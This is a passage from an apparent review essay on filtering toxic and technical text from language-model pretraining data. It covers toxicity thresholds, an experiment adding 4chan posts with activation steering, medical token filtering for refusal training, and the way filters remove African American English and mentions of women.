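The kind of document that scores as toxic may matter more. In C4, highly toxic documents were about 2.5 times as long as average and scored higher on quality than the least toxic ones. Novels partly explain this, since they contain strong language and sex scenes but are well edited. When the researchers removed books from the Pile, another public corpus, toxic output fell by 6.2% and question-answering performance by 2.7%. They trained each model only once, so differences of a point or less could be due to chance.

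Other developers have filtered without this loss. *Dolma* (2024) describes the corpus used to train the first OLMo models. Its developers scored individual sentences for hate and sexual content, and compared a permissive threshold, which removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, with a strict one, which removed 29.1% to 34.9%. Small models trained on the strictly filtered text generally did better on standard tests. The developers still chose the permissive threshold, because their other filters removed mostly different text, so the strict one would have left too few tokens.

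The strict filter may have done so little damage because deleting a sentence leaves the rest of a long document in place, although the classifiers and tests also differed from those of 2023. Shao and colleagues rewrote toxic sentences instead of deleting them. They also found almost no effect on other tasks, and a slight drop in the quality of the model's writing.

### Adding 4chan posts on purpose

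If models learn to recognise abuse from examples, more examples might make abuse easier to suppress later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding posts from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum, to the pretraining text of 1-billion-parameter OLMo models. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, varied the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% of the total in steps of 5 percentage points, and trained two models at each level.

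Their reasoning concerns how a model represents concepts. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity. A model has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where each v is an arrow of length 1 pointing in a concept's direction. The result is 0 if the arrow is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Suppose the arrow for toxicity has a value of 0.8 with the arrow for informal speech. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity then also pushes it 0.8 units along the line for informal speech, so the model may become stilted as well as polite.

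The team first studied a tiny network that had to represent 12 patterns as arrows in four dimensions. At least one of the 12 arrows must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more, and the average in practice was about 0.8. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, its arrows were more entangled than the others. The gap closed as the team added examples.

The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of the language models' attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text. The classifiers were on average about 0.9 percentage points more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained with none, and more heads yielded especially accurate classifiers. The researchers did not measure entanglement in the language models themselves, and this result could come from less entanglement or from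 the model having learned more about abuse.

The main test used steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The researchers steered 30 attention heads at three strengths. Perspective API then rated the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100, using prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and from ToxiGen, which concerns 13 demographic groups. These scores are not percentages of toxic answers. The last column gives the next-token loss on ordinary web text, where a higher number means a less capable model.

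| 4chan share and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 0%, weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 0%, medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 0%, strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10%, none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10%, weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10%, medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10%, strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, training on the 4chan posts made the model more toxic, raising its ToxiGen score from 41.40 to 49.50. With the same weak steering applied to both models, the one trained on the posts scored 16.25 and the one trained without them scored 36.30. The difference between these two scores is a fairer measure of the posts' benefit than the drop from 49.50 to 16.25, because steering also reduces toxicity in a model trained without them.

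The advantage is less clear on RealToxicityPrompts. Under weak steering, the scores were 24.83 and 20.09. Medium steering of the 4chan model gave about the same toxicity as strong steering of the other model, at about the same loss, so the posts brought no real benefit at that level. The researchers also used ToxiGen to look for toxicity inside the models, which may partly explain the larger gain on that dataset. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the probability the model gave to a typical correct token fell by almost half.

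The benefit also appeared after preference tuning, where the ToxiGen score was 38.86 for the model without 4chan text and 27.45 for the model with 10%. After supervised fine-tuning the difference was only small, 39.27 against 37.62. In the steered models, toxicity rose again beyond 10% 4chan text but stayed below the level of the model with none.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts. Without steering, about four-fifths of the attacks succeeded on each model. With strong steering, 46% succeeded on the model trained without 4chan text and 38.5% on the model trained with it. The test had 200 prompts, so the gap is 15 successful attacks and could be due to chance.

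This experiment provides little evidence about broad knowledge. On a test where guessing scores 25%, all the models scored between 31% and 33%, so they had little knowledge to lose. The 10% model had also trained on about a tenth more text in total. 4chan is an extreme source, chosen for its abusive content, so the result doesn't show that a developer should keep instructions for making weapons.

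*IF-GUIDE* (2025) makes a model less toxic by suppressing the influence of toxic text instead of adding more of it. It estimates how much each token in the training data contributes to toxic output, then targets the worst ones during training. The paper reports up to ten times less toxicity than in an untreated model and up to three times less than with other methods, including preference tuning. Nobody has compared the two approaches under the same conditions.

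### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

The 4chan result suggests that it might be hard to train a model without medical knowledge to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested this on their largest models. They fine-tuned each one to give a one-sentence refusal to common health questions and a normal answer to general requests, then tested it on new questions of both kinds. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

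The model trained with medical tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it refused general requests no more often than before. The model that saw medical tokens but was not trained to predict them refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with whole documents removed learned the distinction badly and refused general requests almost as often as health questions.

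Rathi and Radford suggest that the first model had an easier task. Most medical words never appeared in its training data, so it could learn to refuse any question that contained unfamiliar words. Toxic remarks don't provide this clue, because they usually consist of words that appeared many times in harmless training sentences.

A second test supports this explanation. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. Classifiers trained on the filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical text nearly as well as those trained on the unfiltered one, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to refuse a whole subject, but would struggle to teach it to refuse only some questions within it.

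The refusal test also leaves out the hardest cases. It uses general requests, which are very different from health questions, so the result doesn't show whether the model would refuse harmless questions close to medicine, such as how muscles work.

### Abusive style and technical knowledge

The results of the two experiments may be compatible. A model may need examples of abuse to recognise it, but may only need to recognise a technical subject to refuse to discuss it.

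Some of the evidence fits this idea well. Models trained without toxic documents were worse at recognizing toxicity, even after fine-tuning, and adding 4chan posts made models better at it. In the SafeLM experiments, training only on the safest pages made a model less safe. By contrast, removing medical tokens made it easier to get a model to refuse the whole subject.

Deleting medical tokens made refusal easier to learn, but deleting medical documents did not, even though both targeted the same knowledge. The benefit seems to depend on how thoroughly the filter removes a subject's vocabulary, as well as on the subject itself. A document filter removes many medical pages but leaves medical words in the others, so unfamiliar words are a less reliable sign that the model should refuse.

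A useful chatbot often has to make distinctions within a subject, for example by explaining how to treat someone exposed to a nerve agent but not how to make the agent. The neurology test suggests that making these distinctions takes knowledge of the subject, just as recognising abuse does. A developer who wants the model to refuse all questions about a subject can therefore safely remove more text about it than one who wants the model to answer carefully.

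A direct test would remove abusive text and technical text from the same corpus by the same method, then give all the models the same refusal training. The existing studies differ too much for this comparison. Li and colleagues added whole posts and measured how toxic the output was, while Rathi and Radford removed single tokens and counted refusals.

### Whose text the filters delete

Filters remove some people's writing more often than others'. Dodge and colleagues measured this in 2021 for C4's list of obscenities, using a program that estimates which variety of English a document is written in. Filtering with this list removed 42% of documents labelled African American English, a variety that many Black Americans speak, and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned. It removed 6.2% of documents labelled White-aligned. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of the corpus.

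The list also tended to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

Newer filters have a similar bias. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity or quality on web documents in African American Language, the paper's term for the same variety, and in the English associated with White Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language documents. The variety's share was at most 0.18% in each of the 12 corpora examined. It was lowest, at 0.0009%, in FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered selection of educational pages from FineWeb. The share in FineWeb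 itself was about 0.03%.

All these figures depend on a labelling program that makes many mistakes. Deas and colleagues used the same program as the 2021 study and asked three native speakers of African American English to check its results in C4. The speakers found features of African American English in only 23% of the documents that the program had labelled as such with at least 90% confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true removal rate for African American English could therefore be higher or lower than 42%.

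Keeping more of this text would not be enough to represent its speakers well. The native speakers thought that 51% of the C4 documents containing features of the variety were probably not written by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the variety. The speakers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, although they rarely agreed on which ones.

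A filter can also change who a corpus is about. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) applied seven filters to five samples of Common Crawl pages and counted the mentions of named people each filter removed. It grouped the people by gender and by whether they came from Western or formerly colonised countries. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each of three filters removed.

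| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's list of obscenities | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quality filter modelled on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The filters aimed at harmful text removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, while the quality filters removed mentions of men more often. The first pattern is partly due to pornography. The Western women whose mentions these filters removed were most often pornographic actors, and a developer may want to remove those mentions.

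The harm filters had little overall effect. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% (calculated from the table) after applying the list of obscenities. The quality filter raised their share to 24.7%. The web's existing imbalance therefore mattered far more than any harm filter. The method covers only people well known enough to appear in a public database, so it can't be used to tell what happens to pages about anyone else.

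None of these three studies trained models on the filtered and unfiltered text. Dodge and colleagues plausibly argue that a model will serve people worse if it has seen little of their writing, but the removal rates don't show how much worse.

### Choosing between two thresholds

A developer training a general chatbot on C4 might have to choose between deleting documents that score above 0.9 for toxicity and deleting those that score above 0.5. The results of Longpre and colleagues give a rough idea of the consequences. The 0.5 threshold deletes another 19% of the corpus and reduces toxic output by 35.0% instead of 9.0%. It also lowers performance by another 0.9 points in recognising toxicity and 1.3 points in question answering.

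Let g be the value the developer places on each point of reduction in toxic output, d the value of a point in recognition and k the value of a point in question answering. The stricter threshold is better when

26.0g > 0.9d + 1.3k

If the developer values the two abilities equally, this is true as long as a point of ability is worth less than about 12 points of toxicity. Most developers of a general chatbot would probably choose the stricter threshold on these terms. A company building an abuse detector would value recognition much more, and the 2023 results suggest it should keep the toxic documents and delete some of the mildest ones instead.

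The 9.0% gain from the looser threshold is doubtful. It is an average over three tests, and more than two-thirds of it comes from a small, uncertain change in one of them. On non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the score fell from 41.8 to only 40.3 with the looser threshold, but to 30.0 with the stricter one.

This calculation describes models without safety training. If the developer keeps the model closed, users see only what remains after post-training and any output filters. If these stop 90% of the toxic output whichever threshold the developer chose, the extra gain from strict filtering shrinks from 26.0 points to 2.6, and the looser threshold is better if a point of ability is worth more than about 1.2 points of toxicity. The 4chan experiment suggests that the remaining gain could disappear, because the model trained on more abusive text became less toxic after preference tuning.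 For a closed model, the looser threshold is therefore usually better.

The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on those later safeguards. Anyone who downloads the model can switch off steering or train away its refusals, and some people will use the base model directly. The full 26 points therefore matter, which favours the stricter threshold. Adding 4chan posts would be a poor choice, since they made the model more toxic without steering. Strict filtering mainly protects users who mean no harm, because someone who wants abusive output can fine-tune the model on abusive text.

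In either case, the developer should first check whose writing the stricter threshold would remove. Native speakers could read a sample of the documents that score between 0.5 and 0.9 and mark the harmless ones. If the filter misclassifies a dialect as abuse, correcting the classifier is better than loosening the threshold, which would also let more real abuse through.

The choice is different for dangerous technical knowledge. Developers of open models have good reason to remove as much text on a narrow subject as possible and then train the model to refuse questions about it. Developers of closed models may need to keep more of that text so the model can give careful answers about treatment and prevention.
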